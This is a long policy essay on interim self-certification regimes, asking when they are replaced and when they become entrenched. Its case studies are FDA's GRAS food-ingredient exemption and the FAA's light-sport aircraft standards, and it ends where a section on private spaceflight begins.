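# Interim Self-Certification of New Technologies: When It Is Replaced and When It Stays

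## What an interim self-certification regime is and how one can end

Self-certification is a producer's declaration, without a prior outside check, that its product or practice meets a requirement. The CE mark on many goods sold in the European Union rests on such a declaration. Many of these arrangements are permanent and attract little attention. Others began as stopgaps, when a new technology reached the market before anyone outside the industry had written a standard for it or trained people to inspect it, and officials let the makers certify themselves in the meantime.

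An interim regime is an arrangement that its creators described from the start as lasting only until something else was ready. Some interim regimes are replaced more or less on time. Others last well past their intended end because removing them has become costly, unlawful or unwanted, which is called entrenchment. Why some regimes end and others stay is a practical question for any government facing a new technology, including those now deciding what should follow the safety frameworks that developers of the most capable AI models write and apply themselves.

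### Four questions behind one word

The word "self-certification" conflates four questions that a law can settle separately: who writes the standard, who checks compliance, who sees the evidence, and who can punish a false claim.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a firm is the first to sell a battery that hangs on a garage wall and stores power from solar panels. The main hazard is fire, and no standard exists, so the firm's engineers devise their own test. They overheat one cell and watch whether the cell beside it ignites. They keep the video and print "fire-safe" on the box. The firm has written the standard, checked compliance and kept the evidence, and no regulator has any specific power to act if the label is false.

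Suppose that a committee of manufacturers, fire officers and insurers then publishes a harder test, in which three cells overheat at once in a closed cabinet. This is an external standard, meaning that someone other than the firm wrote it. It is also a consensus standard, because industry, users and officials agreed on it in a standards body. The firm no longer controls the standard, but it may still run the test itself and sign a statement of compliance. In that document, the firm declares that the battery meets the named standard and accepts responsibility for the claim.

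Conversely, the firm can pay an independent laboratory to confirm that the battery passes the original one-cell test, even though there is no committee. A buyer may well find the certificate from this third-party assessment more reassuring than the firm's signature, but it confirms only that the battery passes an easy test the firm chose.

Access to the evidence varies just as much. A regulator might read the test results before the first sale, on request, or only after a fire. Penalties also vary. A firm that signs a false certification might be prosecuted, lose a government contract, or suffer only embarrassment. Penalties are especially important in government purchasing, because a buyer who does not inspect has little to rely on except the supplier's fear of the consequences of lying. In that setting, self-certification of a supplier's practices is called self-attestation.

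A government can therefore announce the end of self-certification after changing only one of the four answers. Replacing a private test with a public one, for example, is an improvement, but the firm still assesses its own compliance.

### Why governments choose a stopgap

Expertise is usually the first shortage, because the people who understand a new technology mostly work for the firms that make it. The US Congress faced this problem with steamboats, whose boilers often exploded. The Steamboat Act of 1838 told district judges to appoint inspectors who knew the machinery but had no financial interest in manufacturing it. Few such people existed, and some appointees had doubtful credentials. Because the Act never defined "safe", each inspector also used his own definition. Congress had to rewrite the law in 1852 and again in 1871, when it created a central inspection service. Outside inspection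 is not necessarily better than self-certification if the inspectors lack both skill and a standard.

Regulators may also wait because the science is immature. In the battery's first year, nobody may know which test predicts real fires, and a regulator who mandates the one-cell test could make a whole industry spend money measuring the wrong thing. Officials also fear locking in one design. A rule that requires a steel cabinet makes sense for cells that burn, but it may keep a later, non-flammable battery off the market because it lacks a cabinet it does not need. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) makes the general case for temporary laws when a risk is newly recognised and poorly understood, because they let legislators experiment, gather information and adjust.

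One objection to interim self-certification is that firms have a conflict of interest, which is worst early on, when outsiders are least able to spot a weak test. Firms also hold the data needed to write a good external standard, and unless the interim rules require them to share it, the lack of knowledge that justified self-certification can persist for years. Finally, self-certification reduces the pressure to replace it, because the products are already on sale and many buyers will assume that someone has approved them.

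Defenders reply that the realistic alternative was often a ban or no requirement at all, and that a signed claim with a penalty attached is better than either. This argument is strong for the first few years but much weaker by year fifteen, when someone could have trained the experts and collected the data. Much of the dispute over interim self-certification is therefore about how long it should last.

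### Five endings

| Ending | What happens | The garage battery |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | An external standard, an outside check or both take over from the firm's own | A law requires an independent laboratory to run the committee's test before sale |
| Repeated extension | The end date arrives and lawmakers or officials move it | A two-year permission to self-test gets its fourth renewal |
| Conversion into a permanent rule | The government drops the end date and keeps the arrangement | Self-testing becomes the ordinary legal route to market |
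| Repeal without a successor | The government withdraws the requirement and puts nothing in its place | Firms no longer have to declare anything |
| Defeat in court | A judge voids the arrangement or its intended successor | A manufacturer persuades a court that the agency had no power to demand laboratory tests |

Repeated extension is an ending only in a loose sense, since any renewal could be the last. The effect of a defeat in court depends on which rule the judge strikes down. If it is the interim rule, firms may face no requirement at all. If it is the replacement, as in the battery example, self-certification continues even though the government kept its promise.

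### Why stopgaps last, and how they change without ending

Political scientists have a standard account of why arrangements persist after the reasons for them are gone. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, defines path dependence as a process in which switching to a once-plausible alternative becomes harder over time. He illustrates this with an urn holding one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats until the urn is full. The first few draws are largely luck but strongly affect the final mix, and late draws barely change it.

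Pierson takes four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, and all of them could apply to the battery. The firm has paid for a test bench (set-up costs). Its staff have become quick at the paperwork (learning). Installers and insurers accept the firm's form because every other firm uses a similar one (coordination). Laboratories expect self-testing to continue, so none of them buys the equipment for the committee's test, and nobody can perform outside checks when the government wants them (expectations). Pierson thinks politics is more prone to such processes than markets are, because competition corrects fewer mistakes, politicians work to short horizons, and political institutions generally favour the status quo.

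The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis criticized the idea of path dependence, arguing that only correctable errors matter and that investors who can profit from the better option will usually correct them. Pierson replies that nobody can patent a better public institution or raise venture capital to build one, which seems right for product regulation. Page (2006) objects in *Path Dependence* that the term is now used loosely, for almost any process in which someone can claim evidence of increasing returns. A stopgap may last because it works or because nobody has looked at it, so long survival is poor evidence of path dependence without proof that switching became harder.

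A regime that survives may still have changed. In the introduction to *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) complained that scholars tended to understate change by treating whatever they observed as minor adjustment within a stable system. Mahoney and Thelen build on that work in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, which sorts gradual change into four kinds. Displacement, the removal of old rules in favour of new ones, corresponds to replacement in the table above, while the other three leave the old rules in place.

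Layering adds new rules on top of or beside the existing ones. For example, a government might let battery makers keep testing themselves but start requiring them to report every fire.

Drift occurs when a rule stays the same while the circumstances it applies to change. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which loses value as prices rise unless Congress passes a new law. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker, 2004) finds drift across American social programmes, most of which resisted cuts but covered less and less of the risk people faced. A self-testing rule written for batteries in a few hundred garages drifts when firms begin to install the same batteries in the basements of apartment blocks.

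Conversion is the use of a rule for a purpose its makers did not intend. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts, and companies then persuaded federal courts to apply it against labour unions. The battery maker's declaration would be converted if lawmakers had meant it to inform buyers and the firm came to use it as a defence when buyers sued. Conversion into a permanent rule is different, because the purpose stays the same and only the end date disappears.

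Mahoney and Thelen argue that the kind of change to expect depends on how easily defenders of the old rule can block reform and how much discretion officials have in applying it. Where blocking is easy, reformers rarely achieve displacement. They resort to layering if the rule leaves officials little discretion, while drift is likely if it leaves them a lot. Where blocking is hard, displacement and conversion become feasible. Blocking is easy in the United States. Commenting on Hacker's work, Farrell (2005) observes in *Layering and Drift* that the number of points at which someone can veto a decision makes it extremely difficult to abolish a programme. On this theory, American stopgaps should more often acquire additions or go out of date than disappear. Béland and Powell warn that labels such as drift and layering often describe an episode without explaining it.

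### What research on expiry dates has found

One remedy for entrenchment is to write an end date into the law. Such provisions, called sunset clauses, are as old as the United States. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry argued that without one, the president or a single chamber could block the repeal of a tax law. Gersen, who recounts the debate, points out that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. An end date therefore requires the firms that like self-certification to find a majority to keep it, instead of requiring their opponents to find a majority to remove it.

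*New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) reports that most of the temporary laws it studied in the Israeli parliament, the Knesset, expired, although many scholars assume that legislators renew such laws almost automatically. Temporary laws rose from 3.49% of legislation in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. But these findings cover temporary laws in general, and legislators may be less willing to let a stopgap expire once an industry depends on it.

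Experiments suggest that one reason is that people support a policy more simply because it already exists. In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked 1,206 Israelis about a policy that would allow physical measures in the interrogation of terrorism suspects. When the researchers presented the policy as new, 59.2% approved it. When they presented it as already in force, 74.8% were willing to extend it, and whether it had run for six months or five years made no significant difference. The researchers gave respondents no information about whether the policy had worked.

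The common belief that an end date wins over opponents at the outset has less support. In the same Israeli experiment, people who saw a single proposal approved temporary and permanent versions at similar rates. Temporary approval became the most popular choice only in a later experiment that offered it alongside permanent approval and rejection. In *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, Underhill and Ayres (2022) tested 1,639 American adults and found no overall increase in support from a sunset clause, although liberals were more supportive of conservative laws that had one. Both teams surveyed the public on subjects far from product safety, so their results are at best suggestive about legislators and regulators.

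Renewal dates do not reliably produce a fresh look at the evidence. Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) concludes that sunset provisions tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Many US states adopted periodic sunset reviews of their agencies from 1976 onwards, but a 1990 survey cited by Underhill and Ayres found that twelve had given them up. The reasons they gave included cost and lobbying by vested interests. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more favourable, associating the adoption of such laws with a 27% rise in a state's output per person within ten years. That is an implausibly large effect for a review procedure, and the estimate shrinks considerably when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. They also find, more plausibly, that reviews achieve something when termination is a real possibility, and that agencies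 learn over time how to survive them.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* presents a model in which renewal depends on whether certain key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would otherwise apply, not on the temporary policy itself. Suppose the battery makers' permission to self-test lapses before the committee has finished its standard. The law then reverts either to a ban on sales or to no requirement, and legislators who dislike both will vote for an extension. If the model is right, an end date does little good unless an acceptable replacement is ready.

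Many interim regimes have no end date and let self-certification continue until a standard is ready. Underhill and Ayres discuss a stricter device, the conditional sunset, under which a law expires unless events satisfy a test set in advance. The two differ in who gains from delay. Under the open-ended regime, manufacturers gain because each month of delay extends self-certification, and they may well have seats on the committee writing the standard.

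### The choice of cases and its limits

The histories that follow cover food ingredients, light aircraft, private spaceflight, self-driving vehicles, supplier cybersecurity, diagnostic tests and the power grid. Each regime either had a promised successor or contrasts directly with one that did. Light-sport aircraft, for instance, contrast with private spaceflight because the same US agency oversees both on very different terms.

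This sample of well-documented cases over-represents failure and conflict, because disasters and disputes produce inquiries, audits and court records, while a stopgap that worked quietly and was replaced on schedule leaves few records. The sample is therefore unsuitable for estimating how often interim self-certification goes wrong, but it is better evidence of how it goes wrong and what people tried next.

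Most of the cases are also American. The United States has many veto points and frequent litigation against agencies, which may produce more extensions and more defeats in court than a parliamentary system would. Only diagnostic tests allow a close comparison, because the European Union faced a similar problem with them at about the same time.

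## Food ingredients: companies deciding for themselves what is safe

A company in the United States can put a new ingredient in food without telling the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if it concludes that qualified experts generally recognize the ingredient as safe for its intended use. The exemption that allows this dates from 1958 and has no end date. The interim regime began in 1997, when FDA invited companies to send it voluntary notices of their conclusions while it finished a rule on the subject. FDA finished the rule nineteen years later and kept the notices voluntary. In August 2026 it proposed to make them mandatory.

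### The 1958 exemption

Congress passed the Food Additives Amendment when the public was worried about the growing use of chemicals in food. Under the amendment, the maker of a food additive must show FDA, before selling it, that there is a reasonable certainty of no harm from its intended use. If the evidence persuades FDA, the agency issues a regulation setting the conditions of use.

The amendment defines "food additive" as almost anything that becomes part of food or affects its characteristics, but excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). Without the exclusion, makers of vinegar, baking powder and common spices would have needed FDA's approval to keep selling them.

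Experts can recognize an ingredient as safe based on its common use in food before 1958 or on scientific evidence, so both old and new ingredients can qualify for the exemption. The court ruling that upheld the voluntary system, *Center for Food Safety et al v. Price et al* (Broderick, 2021), mentions enzyme-treated pea protein and oat polar lipid extract among the substances that manufacturers have judged to be generally recognized as safe (GRAS).

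The exemption covers a particular use of a substance, not the substance itself. For example, FDA lists caffeine as GRAS in cola-type drinks at up to 0.02%, but a company that wants to add it to an alcoholic drink has to justify that use separately.

### How a company reaches a GRAS conclusion

A firm that wants to add a new plant protein to snack bars first specifies which foods will contain the protein, how much they will contain, and for what purpose. It then describes the protein and how it is made, and estimates how much of it people will eat.

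Next the firm assembles its safety evidence. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (1997), the proposal that introduced the notices, calls this the technical element. The safety standard is the same as for a food additive. If the firm relies on science rather than a long history of use, it needs the same quantity and quality of evidence that a food additive would require.

The firm must also show that the protein's safety is common knowledge among experts, which distinguishes a GRAS substance from a food additive. The data must be generally available, which usually means publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and there must be a consensus among qualified experts about what they show. The experts need not be unanimous, but a severe conflict between them rules out GRAS status. If the published studies leave questions open, the firm can point to review articles, cite a body such as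 the National Academy of Sciences, or convene its own expert panel.

Confidential data can support the conclusion that a substance is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) but cannot be essential to it. FDA applied this test to lactase, an enzyme that reduces the lactose in milk, when a producer trapped it in cellulose triacetate fibres. In 1984 the agency affirmed that the enzyme was GRAS, but it treated the fibre material as a food additive because the safety information about that material was not generally available.

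Once a firm concludes that a use is GRAS, it can start selling. If FDA later disagrees, the firm has to prove that the use is GRAS. FDA can send a warning letter, alert the public, act to stop distribution or issue an order declaring that the use is not GRAS. But nobody has to tell FDA about the firm's conclusion, and the firm can keep its decision to rely on the studies private even though the studies themselves have to be public.

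### Why FDA preferred notices to petitions

FDA first tried to list the exempt substances itself. It published a list in 1959 but conceded that a complete one would be impracticable. Companies that wanted reassurance about unlisted ingredients asked FDA for informal opinion letters, which often only the company saw. In 1969 FDA removed cyclamates, a family of sweeteners, from the list because research had linked them to bladder tumours in rats. President Nixon ordered a re-examination of GRAS substances, and FDA revoked its earlier opinion letters.

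The re-examination left out many ingredients that companies had judged GRAS on their own, so in 1972 FDA created a petition process for those. It announced each petition in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invited comments. Its scientists reviewed the data and wrote a detailed explanation of why the use was generally recognized as safe and not merely safe, which FDA published with a regulation. FDA gives canola oil and whey as examples. Petitions were voluntary, and a company could sell the ingredient while it waited, so the process gave it an official endorsement but no new permission.

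By 1997 FDA thought many companies were not petitioning because of the work involved. It proposed that a company instead send a signed notice summarizing its evidence, and that FDA reply by letter. FDA expected this simpler procedure to attract more companies and so improve its knowledge of what was in the food supply. It also wanted to free staff to give guidance on complex ingredients and to review additive petitions, which the law required. It described the change as legally neutral because one voluntary procedure would replace another.

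The drawback was a weaker official judgement on each ingredient. Under the petition process, FDA generally received the underlying study data and affirmed that a use was GRAS. Under the notice procedure, it evaluates the company's summary and replies that it has no questions, that the notice does not provide a sufficient basis for a GRAS conclusion, or that it has stopped evaluating the notice at the company's request. In a "no questions" letter, FDA states that it has not made its own determination.

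More companies did bring their safety conclusions to FDA. The agency's final rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2016), reports 614 notices for human food by the end of 2015, or about 34 a year, compared with about eight petitions a year in the decade to 1996. The increase shows that critics were wrong to predict that companies would avoid a procedure that brought public scrutiny without formal approval. But nobody knew how many safety conclusions companies had reached, so the share that reached FDA was unknown.

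### An interim policy that lasted nineteen years

In its 1997 proposal, FDA invited companies to start sending notices immediately, while it worked on the final rule. The first arrived in 1998. The invitation had no expiry date, and finishing the rule would have changed little for companies or the agency, so neither had a strong reason to hurry.

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, urged FDA to finalize its 1997 proposal, and FDA reopened it for comment that December. In February 2014 the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group, sued to have the proposal thrown out, which would in effect have brought back petitions. According to Keller and Heckman's *Final GRAS Regulation Putting Voluntary Notification Procedure in Place*, the case ended in a consent decree requiring a final rule by 31 August 2016. FDA published the rule two weeks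 early, making the interim policy permanent.

On the day the rule was published, the law firm Covington wrote in *FDA Issues a Final Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2016) that it "mostly codifies the status quo" and that industry had in effect been operating under the proposal for years. The rule newly required companies that chose to notify FDA to certify that their notice was balanced and included unfavourable information, and to explain how a use could be generally recognized as safe if some of the safety data were secret. FDA gave itself 180 days to reply, with a possible 90-day extension, instead of the 90 days it had proposed in 1997.

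The Center for Food Safety and other groups sued again in 2017, arguing that FDA had handed its duty to ensure food safety to manufacturers. Federal judge Vernon Broderick ruled for FDA in September 2021. He reasoned that the agency could still reject a company's conclusion and take enforcement action, and that manufacturers would have had the same freedom if FDA had issued no rule at all. Because the statute did not specify whether companies must notify FDA, he upheld the voluntary system under the *Chevron* doctrine, which required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Broderick called some of the groups' concerns legitimate but said the remedy had to come from Congress. The groups mainly objected to the 1958 exemption, which would have stayed in place even if they had defeated the 2016 rule.

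### What FDA does not know

The fullest outside review of the system is GAO's *Food Safety* (2010). The auditors analysed FDA's database of notices from 1998 to 2008, examined 11 citizen petitions about GRAS substances, and interviewed officials, companies, consumer groups and academics. They concluded that FDA's oversight did not help ensure the safety of all substances newly judged to be GRAS, because the agency generally had no information about conclusions that companies did not report to it. FDA had not issued guidance on how to document a conclusion or monitored whether companies reached them properly. It also had not systematically reconsidered older GRAS substances since the 1980s, and it had decided only one of the 11 petitions, which dated from 2004 to 2008.

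GAO also looked at engineered nanomaterials, which manufacturers make at a tiny scale to obtain unusual properties. These could enter American food as GRAS substances without FDA's knowledge, while Canada and the European Union required companies to submit them to regulators first. GAO studied procedure and did not measure how many unsafe ingredients were on sale. It mainly recommended that FDA develop a strategy to require basic information from every company that concluded a substance was GRAS. FDA generally agreed, but a follow-up article, *Ten years post-GAO assessment, FDA remains uninformed of potentially harmful GRAS substances* (2020), found that the agency had addressed only a few of the criticisms.

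A second concern is who makes the judgement. In 2013, Neltner and colleagues sorted 451 notices by who had decided that the substance was GRAS. An employee of the manufacturer made the decision in 22.4% of cases, an employee of a consulting firm chosen by the manufacturer in 13.3%, and an expert panel selected by the manufacturer or a consulting firm in 64.3%. The manufacturer had therefore chosen the decision-makers in every case, directly or through a consulting firm. The study counted financial ties and did not test whether any of the judgements were wrong. Its sample consisted entirely of notices, which let FDA see the company's reasoning, whereas a decision made without notifying FDA may have no outside reader.

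The number of such cases is uncertain. FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, the economic analysis published with the 2026 proposal, assumes that companies are selling between 1,000 and 3,000 substances based on conclusions they never sent to the agency. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study based on industry interviews and public records. The upper figure is an assumption, and FDA uses the midpoint of 2,000 as its main estimate. Since FDA had accepted 1,309 notices for human and animal food by March 2025, the midpoint implies that it has been notified of roughly 40% of the total. The estimate excludes another 1,740 flavouring substances that a trade association's expert panel has judged GRAS and that no FDA regulation specifically authorizes or prohibits.

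FDA had finished with 1,215 of those notices. It had no questions about 79% of them and formally found an insufficient basis in only 2%. In the other 19%, the company asked FDA to stop its evaluation. A company can avoid an adverse letter by withdrawing its notice, even after FDA has raised doubts, and withdrawing does not oblige it to stop selling the ingredient. During the 2016 rulemaking, some commenters asked FDA to require companies to report any continued use after a withdrawal or an adverse letter. FDA declined, for the same legal reason that it kept notices voluntary.

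### Caffeinated alcohol and trans fat

FDA's final rule describes two cases in which the agency acted against products already on sale. The quicker one concerned alcoholic drinks with added caffeine. In 2010 FDA wrote to four companies selling them. It cited published work in which qualified experts expressed concern about the combination, and said it knew of no data establishing that this use was safe. FDA did not have to prove that the drinks were dangerous, because without a consensus among experts the use was not GRAS. That made the caffeine an unapproved food additive and the drinks unlawful. The federal bureau that regulates alcohol labelling warned the companies that shipping the drinks could also break its own rules, and all four stopped distributing them.

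FDA took much longer to act on partially hydrogenated oils. These were the main dietary source of industrially produced trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease. FDA had never listed the most common of the oils as GRAS, and food makers had used them for many years on their own conclusion that they were. Consumer groups had petitioned FDA about trans fat before GAO's 2010 audit, and GAO named it among the concerns that FDA had largely left unanswered. In November 2013 FDA published new scientific evidence and a tentative finding that the oils were not GRAS for any use. It made the finding final in June 2015, in an order declaring that experts no longer agreed the oils were safe.

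The companies bore the legal burden of proof in both cases, but FDA had to notice the problem, gather the evidence and start proceedings while people went on consuming the products. In discussing energy drinks, FDA acknowledges that it can only react afterwards when a company introduces a new use of caffeine without consulting it, and that it has difficulty working out how much people are consuming.

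### Industry's defence of the exemption

Defenders of the exemption first cite FDA's limited resources. The Safe Food Ingredients Coalition, an industry group, told Judge Broderick's court that voluntary notices let FDA concentrate on higher-priority ingredients and on problems such as foodborne illness and unsafe imports. If companies had to notify FDA of every ingredient, it argued, the agency would be overwhelmed by ingredients already in use. The judge found the point about resources persuasive. At the time, FDA regulated about 78% of the American food supply but spent only 19% of its budget on food.

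A related argument is that most GRAS ingredients pose little risk and many are useful. Some of the notices sent to FDA are for substances that kill microbes in food or reduce its salt content. *Your Review and Input Is Needed* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Haynes Boone, says the exemption gives companies the flexibility to introduce novel ingredients. According to PetfoodIndustry, the American Feed Industry Association has warned against abolishing the exemption, saying it has helped to provide safe animal feed for decades. The Institute of Food Technologists made a similar case after the GAO audit, complaining in *The Future of GRAS* that press coverage had concentrated on the criticism, although GAO had also described how the GRAS concept was useful.

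These are good reasons not to demand full approval for every ingredient. They are weaker reasons not to tell FDA that an ingredient exists, because a notice costs far less than a food additive petition. But the objection about capacity also applies to notices, since FDA gains little from those it has no time to read.

### The 2026 proposal for mandatory notices

The political push came from US health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who in March 2025 directed FDA to explore ending the practice of companies deciding GRAS status for themselves. Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table* (2026) described that practice as a decades-old route to market. FDA published its proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), on 11 August 2026.

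The proposal would require a company to send FDA a notice whenever it concludes that a use of a substance in human or animal food is GRAS. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) explains that some substances would be exempt, including those that FDA has already authorized by regulation or that have been through a successful notification. The scientific criteria for GRAS status would stay the same. The rule would take effect 60 days after FDA published the final version, and companies would then have another 18 months to comply, according to Keller and Heckman's *FDA Announces Proposed Mandatory GRAS Notification Rule* (2026).

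For ingredients already on the market when the rule takes effect, companies could file a "streamlined submission", which gives basic facts about the substance and its use instead of the full safety case. According to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), they would have one year to do so. Even short submissions could be a heavy load for FDA, which has accepted about 48 notices a year since 1998. Its central estimate of 2,000 unreported substances equals about forty years of notices at that rate. The streamlined route would give FDA a much better list of what is in food, but little information about whether the older ingredients are safe.

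Under mandatory notification, companies could still sell an ingredient without premarket approval. Reynolds, Brossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Voluntary to Mandatory* that sales could continue before and during the notification process. FDA would still reply with a letter about the company's reasoning, not a licence. The proposal is a case of layering because it adds a duty to report but leaves the company to check its own compliance.

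It is also unclear whether a company would be penalized for failing to notify FDA. According to Gibson Dunn, FDA intends to treat a failure to notify as one factor in deciding which substances to review after they are on sale. Food Ingredients First (2026) reports criticism that the proposal has no enforcement mechanism. Ignoring the rule would make a review more likely only if FDA learned about the ingredient some other way.

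FDA argues for the change by saying that it often learns an ingredient is unsafe only after people have been harmed, and that shoppers wrongly assume somebody has checked. It estimates that the change would cost about $10.5 million a year over ten years, with a range from $4.1 million to $24.6 million. FDA could not quantify the benefits because it lacked data on how much illness and death improperly classified ingredients cause. The secrecy that the proposal is meant to end also makes the benefits hard to measure.

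### Whether FDA has the authority

Opponents of compulsory GRAS notices can cite FDA's own 2016 statement. When commenters urged the agency to make notices compulsory, it replied, "We agree that we lack express statutory authority". It pointed out that a 1997 law had required it to set up mandatory notification for food-contact substances, such as packaging materials, and that Congress had never done the same for GRAS substances. The law firm Arnall Golden Gregory expects a significant legal challenge and cites the 2016 statement as a reason in *Self-GRAS No More* (2026).

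FDA conceded only that it lacked express authority, meaning a power that a statute spells out. Some commenters had argued that it had an implied power to demand notices, and FDA did not reject that argument. It said it would consider the comments and that a compulsory scheme would need a separate rulemaking. The Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that later sued, insisted at the time that FDA could significantly narrow the exemption under existing law, as Just Food reported. FDA also has a general power to make regulations for the efficient enforcement of the food and drug law, and a duty to ensure that food is safe.

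Both sides can cite the 2021 ruling. Broderick found the statute silent or ambiguous about notification, so FDA can argue that it may require notices as well as invite them. But he doubted that Congress would have imposed such a duty on manufacturers without saying so explicitly, and remarked that it was unclear whether FDA could make notices mandatory. Because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, FDA can no longer count on judicial deference, and a court would have to decide for itself what the 1958 law permits.

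New legislation would remove the doubt about FDA's authority, and JD Supra's *A New Recipe for GRAS* discusses both that question and the reform bills in Congress. Without legislation, a company or trade group could ask a court to strike down the mandatory rule, and a win would probably leave the 2016 voluntary system in force. FDA is accepting comments on its proposal until 9 December 2026 and must consider them before issuing a final rule.

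## Light-sport aircraft and private spaceflight under one US agency

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small recreational aircraft and also licenses the private rockets that carry people into space. In both fields, the government looked to industry to write safety standards through ASTM International. Makers of light-sport aircraft were selling planes built to ASTM standards within a year of the 2004 rule that called for those standards. In private spaceflight, ASTM's committee had published only one standard specific to the safety of people on board by September 2023, almost nineteen years after Congress barred the FAA from writing most rules on the subject.

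The light-sport regime serves as a contrast because the FAA intended it to last. Congress created the spaceflight ban as a stopgap and originally set it to end in 2012, but it now runs until January 2028.

### How a light-sport aircraft gets its certificate

An ordinary aeroplane model needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues after examining the design and test results. This can take years and cost millions of dollars, which is too much for a firm that sells a few dozen two-seaters. In 2004 the FAA created a cheaper route for small, simple aircraft. An aeroplane could qualify if it had no more than two seats, a single piston engine and a top speed of no more than 120 knots in level flight. Unless it operated from water, its take-off weight also had to be no more than 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms).

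Many aircraft of this kind were already flying as amateur-built experimental planes or overweight ultralights. According to the team charter in FAA's *Zodiac Special Review Team Report* (2010), the agency wanted to make them safer without requiring the level of safety expected of type-certificated aircraft. It chose to do this through self-certification to consensus standards.

An ASTM committee writes the standards, and the FAA publishes a notice accepting them. The manufacturer then designs the aircraft to the standard and tests it. The standard for aeroplanes, for instance, requires a wing to withstand manoeuvres at four times the force of gravity, with a further 50% margin before it fails. A separate standard, ASTM (2010), requires each manufacturer to run a quality assurance programme, describe it in a manual and keep a record for every aircraft it builds.

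The manufacturer signs a statement of compliance for each aircraft. The statement identifies the aircraft by serial number, names the standards used, and declares that the aircraft meets them and has passed ground and flight tests. The manufacturer also promises in the statement to monitor the fleet, issue directives correcting any safety problem, and let the FAA into its factory on request. An FAA inspector, or a private representative authorized by the agency, looks over the aircraft and its papers and issues an airworthiness certificate. The FAA does not have to review the stress calculations or repeat the tests.

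The standards change regularly. One notice, FAA (2022), let manufacturers use either the old or the new version of several standards until 25 April 2023. After that, they had to name the new version in their statements. US carmakers also certify their own products, but to standards that the government writes.

### What FAA found in the factories

About four years after the rule took effect, the FAA decided to check how well manufacturers were applying the standards. According to AVweb's *FAA Finds Self-Certification Process Effective For LSA*, two teams of two inspectors visited a random sample of companies and spent an average of eight hours at each. They wanted a general picture of the system and did not audit any particular firm.

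In July 2009, FAA administrator Randy Babbitt said accident rates for factory-built light-sport aircraft were in line with the rest of general aviation, FlightGlobal reported. But FAA's final report, *Light-Sport Aircraft Manufacturer Assessment* (2010), found poor documentation and inconsistent adherence to the standards. Most of the 30 facilities inspectors visited could not fully support their claims of compliance, according to AVweb. The inspectors concluded that FAA should reconsider "relying solely on the manufacturer's statements of compliance" when issuing certificates.

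These findings are compatible with Babbitt's remark. A firm can build a sound aircraft and keep bad records, and most light-aircraft accidents result from how people fly, so an ordinary accident rate is weak evidence that the wings meet the standard. The inspectors found that many manufacturers could not prove the statements they had signed, and that the people issuing certificates had not noticed. The FAA's own designees did not fully understand the requirements either, according to *LSA audit standards could address issues in FAA report*, published by AOPA, the main US association of private pilots.

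Industry responded by drafting an audit standard to give manufacturers a clear way to demonstrate compliance. The FAA took two more years to issue a formal policy. *Issuance of Special Airworthiness Certificates for Light-Sport Category Aircraft* (2012) explained how the agency would assess whether manufacturers' statements were accurate and whether aircraft conformed to the standards they named. Manufacturers continued to self-certify, but with a greater chance that someone would check.

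### The Zodiac breakups

The Zodiac CH 601 XL was a two-seat metal aeroplane that one company sold ready to fly under the light-sport rule and another sold as a kit for amateur builders. In April 2009 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot regulate, counted six Zodiacs that had broken up in flight since 2006, killing ten people. It urged the FAA to ground the aircraft. The NTSB suspected flutter, a self-reinforcing vibration that can tear off a wing in seconds, and also wanted stricter ASTM requirements to prevent it.

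FAA had been monitoring the Zodiac since 2006, after several structural failures, but did not ground it immediately. Another Zodiac broke up in November 2009. The manufacturer then directed owners of factory-built Zodiacs to modify the aircraft before flying again, and FAA stopped certifying new ones that lacked the changes. The agency's special review, published in January 2010, found that the designers had calculated the wing's strength from loads lower than the ASTM standard required for an aeroplane of that weight, but it did not identify a single cause of the failures.

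The manufacturer had therefore signed statements that were wrong about the strength of the wings, and nobody outside the company established this until people had died. A reviewer who checked the load calculations before the first sale might well have caught the error. However, the Zodiac was one of more than 60 light-sport designs, and type-certificated aircraft have had structural failures too. The published standard helped once the accidents began, because investigators could compare the design with a specific requirement and the manufacturer had already accepted a duty to fix safety problems.

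### The 2025 expansion

The FAA kept self-certification after these findings, and in July 2025 extended it to much larger aircraft. The new rule, Modernization of Special Airworthiness Certification (MOSAIC), removed the 1,320-pound weight limit. An aeroplane can now qualify with up to four seats and a top speed of up to 250 knots, provided its stall speed is low enough. The rule also allows retractable landing gear and other kinds of engine. One argument for removing the weight limit was that it had discouraged manufacturers from building stronger structures and adding safety equipment.

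The certification part of the rule took effect on 24 July 2026. FAA's *Light-Sport Category Aircraft* lists the standards the agency has accepted for the wider category, including new ones for gliders, gyroplanes, multicopters and powered-lift aircraft, which take off vertically and then fly on wings. Manufacturers still sign a statement of compliance. A mistake like the Zodiac's could now affect a faster aircraft carrying twice as many people, so the quality of FAA's later checks matters more than it did in 2004.

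### Private spaceflight: a warning in place of a certificate
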